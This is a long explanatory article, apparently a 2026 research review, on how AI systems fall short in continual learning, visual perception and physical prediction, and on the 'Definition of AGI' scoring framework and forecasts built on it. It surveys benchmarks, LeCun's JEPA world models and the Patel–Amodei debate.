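But a false lesson can do lasting damage. If the client who dislikes rounding rejects a report and the assistant writes "Never round numbers" in its notes, every other client's reports get worse. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) points out that the record of one task can't establish whether a lesson is correct, general or still current. Its remedy is to let the program that manages the notes check them against the working environment with read-only tools. This raised rewards on Continual Learning Bench and reduced the cost of running the agent, with models from both OpenAI and Anthropic.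 It works best for facts such as a database's price format, since the program can look up much less about an employer's unstated preferences.

A correct lesson can also do harm if the software retrieves it for the wrong tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with twelve rounds of code repair. The lessons and completed tasks stayed the same, and only the range of tasks for which the software retrieved each lesson changed. That change alone determined whether a lesson useful for one kind of task improved or harmed overall performance. The software therefore has to store the lesson about rounding with the client's name and retrieve it only for that client.

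As an assistant's notes accumulate, it has to compress and revise them. Robertson, Wang and colleagues (2026) treat the effect as a form of ageing, because the assistant's reliability can change over time even though its weights don't. A better memory system should slow this ageing, but an employer still can't assume that an assistant that does well in its first week will do as well in its sixth month.

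Newer models still get uneven results from experience. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026) gave five agents series of related machine-learning problems, usually with 30 minutes for each. One copy of each agent kept its conversation and files from problem to problem, while another started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way to the deadline, the copies that kept their history led by an average of 24 points out of 100. At the deadline, the average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

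Experience thus made the agents faster without reliably improving their final work. An experienced assistant with plenty of time might produce much the same report as a newcomer. Qin and colleagues also gave agents lessons that matched the task, shuffled lessons, or no lessons. Relevant lessons changed where the agents started and how they searched, but often did not improve the outcome.

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closer to office work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels that build on one another, and an agent must pass each level to reach the next. The best system, Claude Code with Claude Opus 5, passed 47.7% of all levels and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level would pass about 46% of the levels and complete 24% of the tasks. The scores therefore give no clear sign that the agent improved from level to level, although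 later levels may be harder, which could hide some learning.

### Changing the weights in use

Some skills are hard to put into a note. An experienced assistant may see at a glance that a paragraph will annoy their employer but be unable to state the rule behind that judgement. Training can store this kind of judgement in the weights, where it takes up no space in the context window and needs no retrieval.

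Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, developed a method called SEAL in which a model helps to train itself. It works in four steps:

1. The model receives new material and writes several "self-edits", each of which contains training examples and may also specify training settings.
2. The software trains a copy of the model on each self-edit.
3. It tests the updated copies on the task.
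4. Training then makes the model more likely to write the kind of self-edit that led to good results.

The assistant might turn a week of corrections into practice exercises, train on them overnight and start Monday with new weights. Rewriting each correction in several ways would give it more to train on, which matters because six months in one job may yield only a few hundred corrections, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens.

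SEAL needs a test, however, to tell a good self-edit from a bad one. A test can check answers to questions about a document, but there are no right answers to check against when the system is learning an employer's taste. The reward also does nothing to preserve old skills unless the test covers them. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) notes that a self-edit could in principle be any program for changing the system, while SEAL's self-edits produce only training data and settings for a fixed method of updating the weights.

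Google's *Nested Learning* (2025) tackles forgetting through the network's design. An ordinary model has two kinds of memory, a context that changes with every token and weights that stay fixed. Nested Learning adds memory blocks between the two that update at different rates. In the reporting job, a fast block could adjust to today's draft and a slower one to a client's style over several weeks, while the slowest, which holds general language skills, would hardly change. A brief oddity would fade before it affected the slow blocks.

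Google researchers built a model called Hope on this principle and compared it with transformers and modern recurrent networks on continual-learning tasks, language modelling and long documents. Such tests can show whether the memory blocks work, but they are very different from six months of work with shifting rules and contradictory feedback. Hope's design also does not settle how a system should recognise which feedback to retain.

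Work in 2026 moved closer to agents. *Agent-Dice* (2026) combines the weight changes from different tasks so as to strengthen what they share. Its experiments, which include agents that operate graphical interfaces and use tools, produced strong results with few changes to the weights and little extra computation. Another established approach leaves the main weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. An employer could have its own set, and removing it would restore the original model. This protects the model's general skills, but training in the sixth month could still overwrite what the small set learned in the first.

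Company founders are more confident. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who co-founded Oak Lab, calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. The start-up Engram plans to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights, according to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*. Both companies have a commercial interest in the problem being solvable. Even if forgetting were cured, learning the right thing from sparse feedback would remain a problem.

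None of the four benchmarks can show whether they are right. AgentCL evaluated only memory outside the weights, and Asawa and colleagues, Qin and colleagues, and *Continual Learning Exam* all kept the weights fixed. The case for weight updates rests on the weaknesses of notes and context and on smaller experiments, without a direct comparison of the approaches on the same tasks.

Developers normally test a model before release, but those tests would apply less and less as each customer's copy kept learning after release. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that weight-based learning may be closer than people assume, and warns that technical alignment research often assumes that weights are frozen.

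### Patel and Amodei

Dwarkesh Patel centred his forecast on AI's lack of continual learning in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2 June 2025), subtitled "Continual learning is a huge bottleneck". He argued that large companies were slow to transform their work with language models because it was hard to get normal, humanlike labour out of the models, not because management was stuffy. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes him calling the gap a "huge huge problem" and reports that he did not expect a solution within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed with him about the bottleneck.

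In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, published on 2 December 2025, Patel noted that developers were paying for special training environments to teach models to use web browsers and spreadsheets. He argued that this was pointless if models would soon learn such things on the job, and that if they wouldn't, AGI was not close. But training beforehand could still help models that learn on the job, just as people who learn on the job still benefit from years of school first.

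Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the opposing view on 13 February 2026 in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He said that two existing sources of ability, broad training and learning within the context window, "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center", though he didn't know for sure. He also saw "a good chance that in the next year or two, we also solve" the problem of getting a single model to learn on the job. One method he suggested was making contexts longer, which he called an engineering problem.

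Patel pressed Amodei with the example of a video editor who has spent six months learning an employer's tastes. Amodei replied that an AI system could read the history of edits, study the audience's reactions and question the staff. He guessed, with about 50% confidence, that a system as good as that editor would arrive in one to three years, and he was at least 95% sure that one would arrive within ten.

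Amodei and Patel also disagreed about programming. Amodei said that people who use coding agents rarely complain that the model lacks a year's familiarity with the company. In his account, the model reads the code into its context and picks up in minutes what would take a new employee months. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is already a detailed external memory, which few other jobs have.

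Evidence from late 2026 partly supports each of them. Coding agents improved greatly with fixed weights, as Amodei expected. In Asawa and colleagues' software sequence, the best system did about as well starting fresh as it did with experience. That fits his claim that reading the code can replace familiarity with it, though it could also mean that the system failed to learn anything useful. In sales forecasting, where the patterns emerged over time, Claude Code captured 65% of the available gain.

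The evidence from work for a particular employer supports Patel's view, since agents still do much better on freelance projects with a full brief than on the work of Epoch AI's own staff. Lack of context can't be the whole explanation, because one model made a cluttered chart even though it had many examples of the house style. Deployed agents keep notes, but people still do much of the work of supplying examples and correcting the same kinds of mistake.

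Neither forecast has failed yet. Patel's "few years" from June 2025 have not passed, and Amodei's "year or two" ends between February 2027 and February 2028. Amodei's forecast is harder to judge because he said both that developers might solve continual learning and that they might not need to. Both men could claim to have been right if a great deal of well-documented work is automated before any assistant learns a job the way a person does.

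### What would show that the weakness was gone

A fair trial would give an AI assistant and a newly hired person the same job for six months, with the same corrections. Then both of them, and a copy of the AI system with no experience of the job, would write new reports that depend on habits nobody had written down. Continual Learning Bench does not yet include human results for such a comparison, although Snorkel AI is working on human baselines for some of the benchmark's tasks.

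Adapting the normalised gain only requires replacing the maximum score with the experienced person's score. If the fresh copy scores 60, the experienced assistant 75 and the person 90, the assistant has closed half the gap between the fresh copy and the person. The measure makes sense only while the person outscores the fresh copy, so the trial has to use work on which experience still matters.

A result close to 100% across many employers would be strong evidence that developers had overcome the weakness, if the assistant also adopted the new approval rule, kept its older skills and managed its notes without help. The definition in *Continual Learning Exam* covers learning stored in either the weights or saved notes. If the fresh copy scored 85 and the experienced assistant 86, or if the assistant reached 90 because the employer's staff spent every Friday tidying its files, developers would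 have worked around the weakness, not overcome it.

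## Visual perception and prediction of the physical world

The term "poor vision" often covers three separate weaknesses. Given a photograph of a glass near the edge of a table, a model may misread the image and count two glasses. It may read the image correctly but fail to work out how things are arranged in space, such as which side the glass would be on for someone sitting opposite. Or it may do both correctly and still fail to predict what the objects will do, such as that the glass will fall if a hand pushes it over the edge.

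Each weakness may need its own remedy. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the third weakness requires a new kind of system, and he published a plan for one in 2022.

### Misreading an image

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), from Google, provides the most recent evidence on perception. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

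*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the exam's questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on this stricter measure, at 92.4%. Compounding errors explain much of the drop, since a model that is right 97% of the time gets four independent answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The stricter score mostly makes a small error rate easier to see, which is useful to a company that wants to process thousands of scanned forms.

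Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less on these questions than on text and symbols. A likely cause is that an encoder first cuts the picture into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, and the rest of the network works only from those numbers. If they don't capture the steam above a mug, reasoning can't recover it. The exam allowed no outside tools, so a model that could crop and enlarge the picture might do better.

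These results don't show how often models misread images in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, and only where the failure would look absurd to a person. The 73% also depends on how many of the questions contain images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) reduces the problem of selecting questions by model failure, because it established that people can solve its 2,876 questions without considering how models did on them. The questions range from reading text to tracking objects, and models still had consistent weaknesses.

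A misread image can look like bad reasoning. In an example from *Do You See Me* (2025), a model counted the dots in five boxes as 2, 2, 1, 0 and 2 and correctly added these numbers to get 7, but it had misread the dots in the bottom row. Khoja and Hiscott describe a similar effect on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns, where top models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text descriptions. This suggests that perception is the main problem, although whoever writes the descriptions has already picked out the features that matter.

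### Reasoning about space

To answer a spatial question, a model has to combine what it sees into a layout, then work out how that layout would look after a turn or from another position. On part of SPACE, a spatial reasoning benchmark from Apple, people average 88.9%. OpenAI's GPT-4o (May 2024) scored 43.8% and its GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 70.8%, closing 60% of the gap with people in 15 months. On MindCube, which tests memory for spatial navigation, the same two models scored 38.8% and 59.7%, both below the average person.

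When Khoja and Hiscott published these figures in October 2025, they expected ordinary engineering to keep improving them. If progress had continued at a constant pace, models would have reached the human average on SPACE around mid-2026. Progress often slows near the top of a scale, so this projection is only a rough guide to what GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would score.

Some errors on spatial tests come from perception rather than spatial reasoning. *StateSight* (2026) tests whether models can work out spatial arrangements that an image doesn't show directly. The most common errors were in perceiving or reconstructing the image, followed by errors in the approach to reasoning. These categories are not fully distinct, because a model can see every line of a drawing correctly and still assemble the lines into the wrong object.

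A model can also give good directions without having learned a reliable map. In a 2024 experiment, researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. It produced sensible routes but did badly when it had to detour. The model had learned only from directions, so the result is weak evidence about models that also train on maps and photographs.

### Predicting what objects will do

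Psychologists test what babies know about physics by showing them impossible events and checking whether they look longer. *IntPhys 2* (2025), a benchmark from Meta, adapts this method to AI. Models watch computer-generated videos and have to tell possible events from impossible ones, which break one of four principles:

- Permanence means that an object still exists when something hides it.
- Immutability means that it keeps properties such as its shape.
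- Continuity means that it moves along an unbroken path.
- Solidity means that it doesn't pass through other objects.

Guessing gives a score of 50%, and most models in 2025 scored about that. People were almost perfect.

The models could describe a lot of physics in words. 蒋 (2026) writes in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* that a chatbot asked what happens to a glass knocked off a table produces an essay on potential energy and stress waves, while a small child would just say that the glass breaks. The essay may be correct, but this kind of knowledge did not let models notice when a video violated the laws of physics. Some of the failures may again have been perceptual, since a model that samples only a few frames can miss the moment when an object vanishes.

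Newer models still make mistakes about physical situations. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) includes a photograph of horses ploughing and asks whether the chains are bearing the plough's drag. The chains are taut, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered on all three attempts that the chains were slack. This is only one example, but the errors were consistent, so repeated attempts wouldn't fix them.

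The high scores on Humanity's First Exam are limited evidence that models have overcome this third weakness, since only 16 of its 544 questions concern common sense and basic physics. The near-chance results on IntPhys 2 are also more than a year old. There is much better evidence that models can now read most simple images than that they can predict what happens next in a video.

### A roadmap that starts from an architecture

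LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" (2022) describes the design of a complete agent and argues that such a design could learn to reason and plan. The agent has six modules:

- The perception module estimates the current state of the world from sensor data.
- The world model predicts how that state will change, including in response to the agent's own actions.
- The cost module rates how bad each state is. One part of it is fixed, much like pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
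- The actor proposes actions.
- The short-term memory stores past, present and predicted states along with their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

To plan, the actor proposes a series of actions a₀, a₁ and so on. The world model predicts the state that each one would lead to:

s(t+1) = Pred(s(t), a(t))

The agent adds up the costs of the predicted states, C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T), and looks for the series of actions with the lowest total. Suppose a robot wants to reach a plate behind a glass. The world model predicts that the direct movement will knock the glass over, at a cost of 10, and that going round it will take longer, at a cost of 2. The robot can therefore choose to go round without first trying the direct movement. It carries out only the first part of the movement, looks again and makes a new plan. For familiar tasks, the actor can learn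 to respond directly, without the search.

The idea of a world model is much older than the plan. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), lecture notes that LeCun co-wrote, cites the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that people carry small models of reality in their minds and use them to try out actions. The term has since become vague. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom 蒋 quotes, thinks it has come to stand for everything current AI systems lack, while researchers still don't know what such a model should include.

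LeCun's roadmap gives a strong account of what current systems lack and how to fix it. It also suggests a rough order for the work, since an agent needs a working world model before it can plan with one. However, it sets no dates or benchmark scores for judging whether it is succeeding.

### Why JEPA does not predict pixels

The world model is the hardest module to build. One way to train it is to hide part of a video and have a network predict the missing pixels, but many of those pixels are unpredictable. For example, a ball reaching a fork may be equally likely to roll left or right. If the network has to give one prediction and is trained to minimise the squared error of every pixel, the prediction with the lowest expected error is a half-bright ball on both sides, which never happens. Video generators avoid this blur by producing one sharp possible future, but they still have to fill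 in every leaf and blade of grass.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). It predicts a representation, meaning the list of numbers that an encoder produces from the video. In simplified form, training minimises

loss = | P(E(x)) − E′(y) |

Here x is the video with parts hidden, y is the full video, E and E′ are encoders, and P is a network that predicts the representation of the hidden parts. Training also shapes the encoder, so it can keep the ball's position and leave out the grass. An earlier JEPA model for images needed much less computing power than methods that rebuild the pixels, according to the survey *World Models* (2026).

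This freedom to leave things out allows a trivial solution, which researchers call collapse. If the encoder turns every video into a list of zeros, P can predict the zeros perfectly. The loss is then zero, but the representation contains no information.

Meta's V-JEPA 2, a large JEPA model for video, uses two methods to prevent collapse. The encoder that supplies the targets, E′, is a slowly moving average of E, so it changes only a little at each step. Training also never adjusts E′ directly to reduce the loss, which stops the network from reducing the loss by pulling the target towards the prediction. These methods prevent collapse in practice, but the loss formula doesn't rule it out, because an encoder that outputs only zeros would still have a loss of zero.

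LeCun's 2022 plan favoured directly penalising collapse, in which the encoder gives every input the same representation. A method called VICReg measures the standard deviation σ of each number in the representation across many inputs and adds a penalty of max(0, 1 − σ). If the encoder collapses, σ is zero and each number adds the full penalty of 1. A second penalty applies when different numbers carry the same information, because the encoder could otherwise avoid the first penalty by copying one useful number many times.

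### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) trained an encoder with up to a billion weights on more than a million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a second network, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of video from a robot arm. This second network predicts the representation of the next frame after a given movement. The robot videos were not labelled with the task or whether the robot succeeded.

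A person gives the system a picture of the goal. The software samples 800 possible movements, predicts the result of each, and measures how far the representation of that result is from that of the goal. It samples new movements around the best ones, does this for ten rounds, and has the arm carry out the best movement. Then it takes a new camera image and starts again. This is LeCun's planning by minimising cost, with distance from the goal as the cost.

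Assran and colleagues tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that didn't appear in its training data. They compared it with Octo, a model that learns to imitate recorded robot movements. In the second laboratory, they also compared it with Cosmos, an NVIDIA video generator they had adapted to predict the effects of the arm's movements.

| Task | Octo, both labs | V-JEPA 2-AC, both labs | Cosmos, second lab | V-JEPA 2-AC, second lab |
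|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% | 0% | 50% |

Each result from one laboratory comes from only ten trials, so a score of 80% is compatible with a true success rate between about 44% and 97%. The advantage over Octo and Cosmos in placing a cup is too large to be due to chance. But these tasks are simple, and the arm still fails to grasp a box three times in four, so it is far from being useful for housework.

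The researchers also helped the system by giving it two intermediate pictures when it had to pick up and place an object. The first showed the object already in the gripper, which probably explains why the system did better at the whole job than at grasping alone. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Planning further ahead without such help is difficult because errors in the predictions build up and the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially.

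The difference in speed supports LeCun's case against predicting pixels. V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each movement, while Cosmos took four minutes to evaluate a tenth as many candidates, or about 150 times as long per candidate. But NVIDIA had not designed Cosmos to control robots, and as far as Assran and colleagues knew, nobody had used it that way. A newer generator built for robot control might be much faster.

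### The case for scaling

The rival route is to keep enlarging models that learn from text, images and video together. Its supporters can point to the gains on SPACE and MindCube, which came without a new architecture, and to models' success in unfamiliar visual games. They also expect video generators to learn physics, because a network must learn something about how objects move to keep producing plausible frames. Some of these generators already serve as world models. Google DeepMind's Dreamer 4 (2025) learned a simulation of the game Minecraft using only recordings of play, practised inside it, and then mined diamonds in the real game.

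A plausible video can still get the physics wrong. Assran and colleagues complain that researchers studying video generators often measure visual quality and neglect whether the predictions are useful for planning. World Labs, which AI researcher Fei-Fei Li founded in 2024, has shown explorable game environments, film effects and robotics demonstrations made with its Marble platform. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) describes these as closer to demonstrations of ability than to finished products.

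Few tests compare the two routes directly. In one, a system watches kitchen videos and predicts what a person will do one second later, such as "wash sink". Its score is how often the right action is among its five best guesses, averaged over the kinds of action. V-JEPA 2 scored 39.7%, compared with 27.6% for PlausiVL, a system based on a language model with about eight times as many weights. This is good evidence that JEPA learns efficiently from video. It is weaker evidence about the effect of scale, because PlausiVL was tiny compared with the leading models of 2026. V-JEPA 2's accuracy also fell when it had to predict further ahead.

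JEPA had no comparable success on intuitive physics. When Meta released V-JEPA 2 and IntPhys 2 together in June 2025, it acknowledged that its model also fell well short of people on its new physics benchmarks. Another of those benchmarks, MVP, gives credit only when a system answers correctly about both of two nearly identical videos. V-JEPA 2 combined with a language model scored 44.5%, while guessing would score about 25%. Such a low score after training on a million hours of video suggests that predicting representations is not enough to grasp basic physics.

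### AMI Labs in 2026

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and now runs AMI Labs, a start-up with $1.03 billion in funding to build world models, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). In late May 2026, researchers close to him published mathematical support for the representation that JEPA training aims at, along with evidence that current JEPA models still fail when conditions change. These results are compatible because a sound training goal doesn't guarantee that the models trained on it will be robust.

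One response is to let the world model keep learning while it plans. NYU CDS's *The CDS Monthly Research Feature* (2026) describes AdaJEPA, which LeCun developed with Ying Wang and others at New York University. The model adjusts itself when its predictions are wrong, for instance because the lighting has changed or an object weighs less than expected. This would address weaknesses in both learning and prediction.

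AMI Labs has said little publicly. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who worked on V-JEPA 2 and is now the company's vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. ClawBeat reports that the company has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. AMI Labs has announced no milestones that would show whether its plan is on schedule.

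### What would count against LeCun

*A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun still called large language models a dead end in July 2026. He had made a more specific version of this claim in January 2022, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves along when someone pushes the table, so even a future "GPT-5000" trained on text would not learn it. That prediction failed within about a year, when chatbots were answering such questions correctly.

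LeCun's remaining claim, about seeing and acting, is harder to test because the leading models no longer learn from text alone. If one of them mastered physical prediction, he could reply that it succeeded because of the images and video, and that it was no longer a language model. A fair test would first have to define "language model", for example as any model that learns mainly by predicting the next token, whether the token represents text or part of an image.

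Near-human scores by such a model on new, unpublished videos in the style of IntPhys 2 would then be strong evidence against him. So would success on a robot arm in an unfamiliar laboratory, after training on no more than 62 hours of robot video and without intermediate pictures. If JEPA systems passed both tests while several more generations of larger token-predicting models failed, that would be equally strong evidence in his favour. Proofs of famous theorems are much weaker evidence either way, since a system can find them without predicting how physical objects will move.

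LeCun's 2022 plan has no dates, but at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 he said he expected the language-model paradigm to last another three to five years. Within five years, he said, nobody in their right mind would use such models as the central component of an AI system. That forecast runs until January 2030, and almost two years in, language models are still at the centre of the leading systems. The forecast may be hard to judge, because Assran and colleagues have already connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, with good results on questions about videos, and supporters of either approach could call their own component of such a system the central one.

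## A score against human abilities: the "Definition of AGI" roadmap

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) starts from the abilities people have, whereas LeCun's roadmap starts from the modules he thinks a machine needs. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult, and it scores systems from 0% to 100% against that standard. The 33 co-authors include Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, and Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, so people with very different expectations of AI accepted the same list of gaps.

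### From intelligence tests to ten abilities

For more than a century, psychologists have given people mental tests and looked for patterns in the results. Someone who does well on one vocabulary test usually does well on another, but may be only average at mentally rotating shapes. A statistical method called factor analysis uses these patterns to group tests that seem to draw on the same ability. This work led to Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which places dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering a short list, under a smaller number of broad abilities, with general intelligence at the top. Almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to one person at a time now follow the theory, at least implicitly.

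Hendrycks and colleagues adapted ten broad abilities for machines and gave each a weight of 10%.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Get the top mark in American Advanced Placement exams | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve competition problems in algebra | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a series of patterns | 0 | 7 |
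| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just after watching it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Repeat a phone number after two days' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in a minute, and invent no facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech over background noise | 0 | 6 |
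| Speed | React to a signal as fast as an average educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Many of the points depend on pass marks. The four points for avoiding hallucinations require a hallucination rate below 5% on SimpleQA without search. The two points for visual reasoning require more than 80% on each of five benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on one of these, SPACE, so it earned neither point. A model can therefore improve for a long time without gaining a point, then gain several at once.

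The definition describes tasks without tying them to a fixed dataset. Anyone can grade a system, using the best tests available at the time and rephrasing questions to catch memorised answers. This should help the definition outlast particular benchmarks, but two graders may give the same system different total scores.

### Where the 57% came from

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4. Twelve came from tasks with images or sound, which the 2023 version of GPT-4 could not do at all. Another 13 came from mathematics and reasoning, and most of the rest came from reading and checking long texts. The scores for retrieval, storage and speed did not rise.

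The score for storage is zero because the test measures what a system remembers in a new session, and a model with frozen weights keeps nothing from the old one. The grader gives the system some information, lets it have other experiences, and then starts the new session with external tools switched off. In one example, a user tells the system to put a comma before the "and" in a list, and after a week's worth of experience the grader checks whether it does so unprompted.

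Only two of the ten storage points resemble learning a job. One is for applying a user's preferences and corrections, and the other is for carrying out a procedure the system was taught earlier. The other eight are for recalling names, faces, stories, films, numbers and diagrams. A system that kept a complete, searchable record of its past could probably earn those eight without getting any better at its work, if the grader accepted the record as part of the system. The ban on external tools mentions internet search but doesn't make clear whether a memory feature built into the product is allowed.

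In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Results on other tests suggest where newer models would gain points. Gemini 4 Argon gave about two wrong answers per 100 expert questions on AA-Omniscience, so it could plausibly earn the four points for avoiding hallucinations. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at unfamiliar games, so it may well earn the single point for adapting to a rule that changes without warning. The best 2026 models would very probably score above 57%, but any exact total would be a guess without the full set of tests.

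### Seven gaps and three classes of advance

Adam Khoja, one of the 33 co-authors, and the journalist Laura Hiscott turned the score into a roadmap. Khoja and Hiscott sort the advances that could close a gap into three classes:

- "Business-as-usual" research and engineering improves systems step by step with known methods.
- A "standard breakthrough" is about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models in 2024.
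- A "paradigm shift" reshapes the field, as pretrained transformers did.

They assign one of these classes to each of the seven abilities in which the models lost many points.

| Gap | Points GPT-5 missed | Class | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 6 | Business as usual | Fast gains on spatial tests |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 3 | Business as usual | Higher scores when puzzles come as text |
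| Auditory processing | 4 | Business as usual | A small start-up, Sesame AI, had better voice models than the leading companies |
| Speed | 7 | Business as usual | Yearly improvements in speed and cost at a given level of performance |
| Working memory | 6 | Business as usual | Human-level results with text, and gains with images |
| Memory retrieval | 6 | Business as usual | Fewer hallucinations in Anthropic's models than in OpenAI's |
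| Memory storage | 10 | Standard breakthrough | Ideas close to existing methods, and growing investment |

The judgements on auditory processing and retrieval are well supported, because another company had already done better at each. Sesame AI beat much richer companies at speech, so those companies' weakness probably reflected their priorities more than the difficulty of the problem. The low hallucination rates of Google's 2026 models later supported the judgement on retrieval.

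The evidence is much weaker for predicting the physical world, which falls under visual processing. The best models were barely above chance on IntPhys 2, and the AGI score requires more than 85%. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help, calling it "a tide that lifts many boats", but near-chance results give no trend to extrapolate. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) mildly supports their expectation, reporting that some video generators are beginning to learn how the physical world works.

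Memory storage has the least certain classification. Khoja and Hiscott cite Dario Amodei's suggestion that a model could update its weights while it works through its context. They conclude that the field needs an advance like the arrival of reasoning models, but not a new paradigm. However, one plausible idea is weak evidence of how hard the problem is, because researchers often discover a problem's difficulty only after several such ideas have failed.

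Agents have made some progress since. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the Chinese company ByteDance introduced the EdgeBench benchmark in July 2026 to measure how quickly agents improve at a task after deployment. ByteDance chose tasks on which old and new models did about equally well at first, so that later differences would reflect learning. It found that the speed of learning doubled every three months. This makes a standard breakthrough, or even ordinary engineering, look more plausible. But the AGI score tests whether a system keeps what it learned for later sessions, which is different from improving quickly at one task.

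The roadmap has a diagnosis, a measure, dates and a test. But its remedies are mostly estimates of effort, and it sets no required order for closing the gaps.

### Khoja's forecast and two checks

Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model with a score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. If the monthly chance stayed constant, a 50% chance by the end of 2028 would imply only a 68% chance by the end of 2030, so his forecast implies that the monthly chance rises. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, he wrote that the latest models had made him more confident in the forecast, but he left the dates and probabilities unchanged.

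The first check is whether a score above 95% would mean that the main weakness had gone. A model with full marks for nine abilities and m points for storage scores

90 + m

so it passes 95 only if m is greater than 5. A model with no long-term storage would fail even if it were perfect at everything else, which is a sensible feature of the threshold.

The threshold is less strict about learning on the job. A model could lose both points for applying preferences and procedures, plus two more for failing to recognize physically impossible videos, and still pass with 96%. That model would lack much of what Dwarkesh Patel and Yann LeCun, for different reasons, think current models need.

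The second check concerns the number of gaps. If each of the seven has a 90% chance of closing by a given date and they are independent, the chance that all of them close is

0.9^7 ≈ 0.48

Someone can therefore be confident that each gap will be closed and still give even odds that all of them will be. On the same assumption, each gap would need a 97% chance of being closed for the whole list to reach Khoja's 80%.

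But the gaps are not independent. More computing power, better training methods and continued investment would help with most of them, while a financial crash would slow work on all of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that progress stays fast, in which case each gap closes with probability 97%, and a 20% chance that it stalls, in which case each closes with probability 62%. Each gap still has a 90% chance overall. The chance that all seven close is now

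0.8 × 0.97^7 + 0.2 × 0.62^7 ≈ 0.65

The figure rises because the failures are concentrated in the futures where progress stalls, so more futures have no failures. If the gaps were perfectly correlated, the figure would reach 90%.

Evidence for such shared causes comes from two studies, cited by Hendrycks and colleagues, which found that many AI capabilities correlate highly with the computing power used in pretraining. Some gaps also overlap directly. At least nine of GPT-5's 43 missing points, in visual processing and visual working memory, depend on images or video, so better perception would raise more than one score.

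Storage is the exception, because its score stayed at zero while the total rose by 30 points. Whatever raised the other scores had no measurable effect on it. If there is an 85% chance that all six engineering gaps close and an independent 60% chance that the storage gap closes, the chance of both is 51%, close to Khoja's figure for 2028. On those assumptions, the forecast depends mostly on when one expects a breakthrough in storage.

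### Whether the ten abilities deserve equal weight

Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally because nobody knows how much each one matters in a machine, and they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The choice has a modest effect on the total. GPT-5 would score 51% if storage counted for 20% and the other nine abilities split the remaining 80%, and it would score 60% if speed were left out.

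The weights within each ability are odder. Planning is worth one point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and transcribing speech is worth four, the same as avoiding hallucinations. The long-task results suggest that employers would rank these quite differently, although Hendrycks and colleagues say they are not trying to predict automation.

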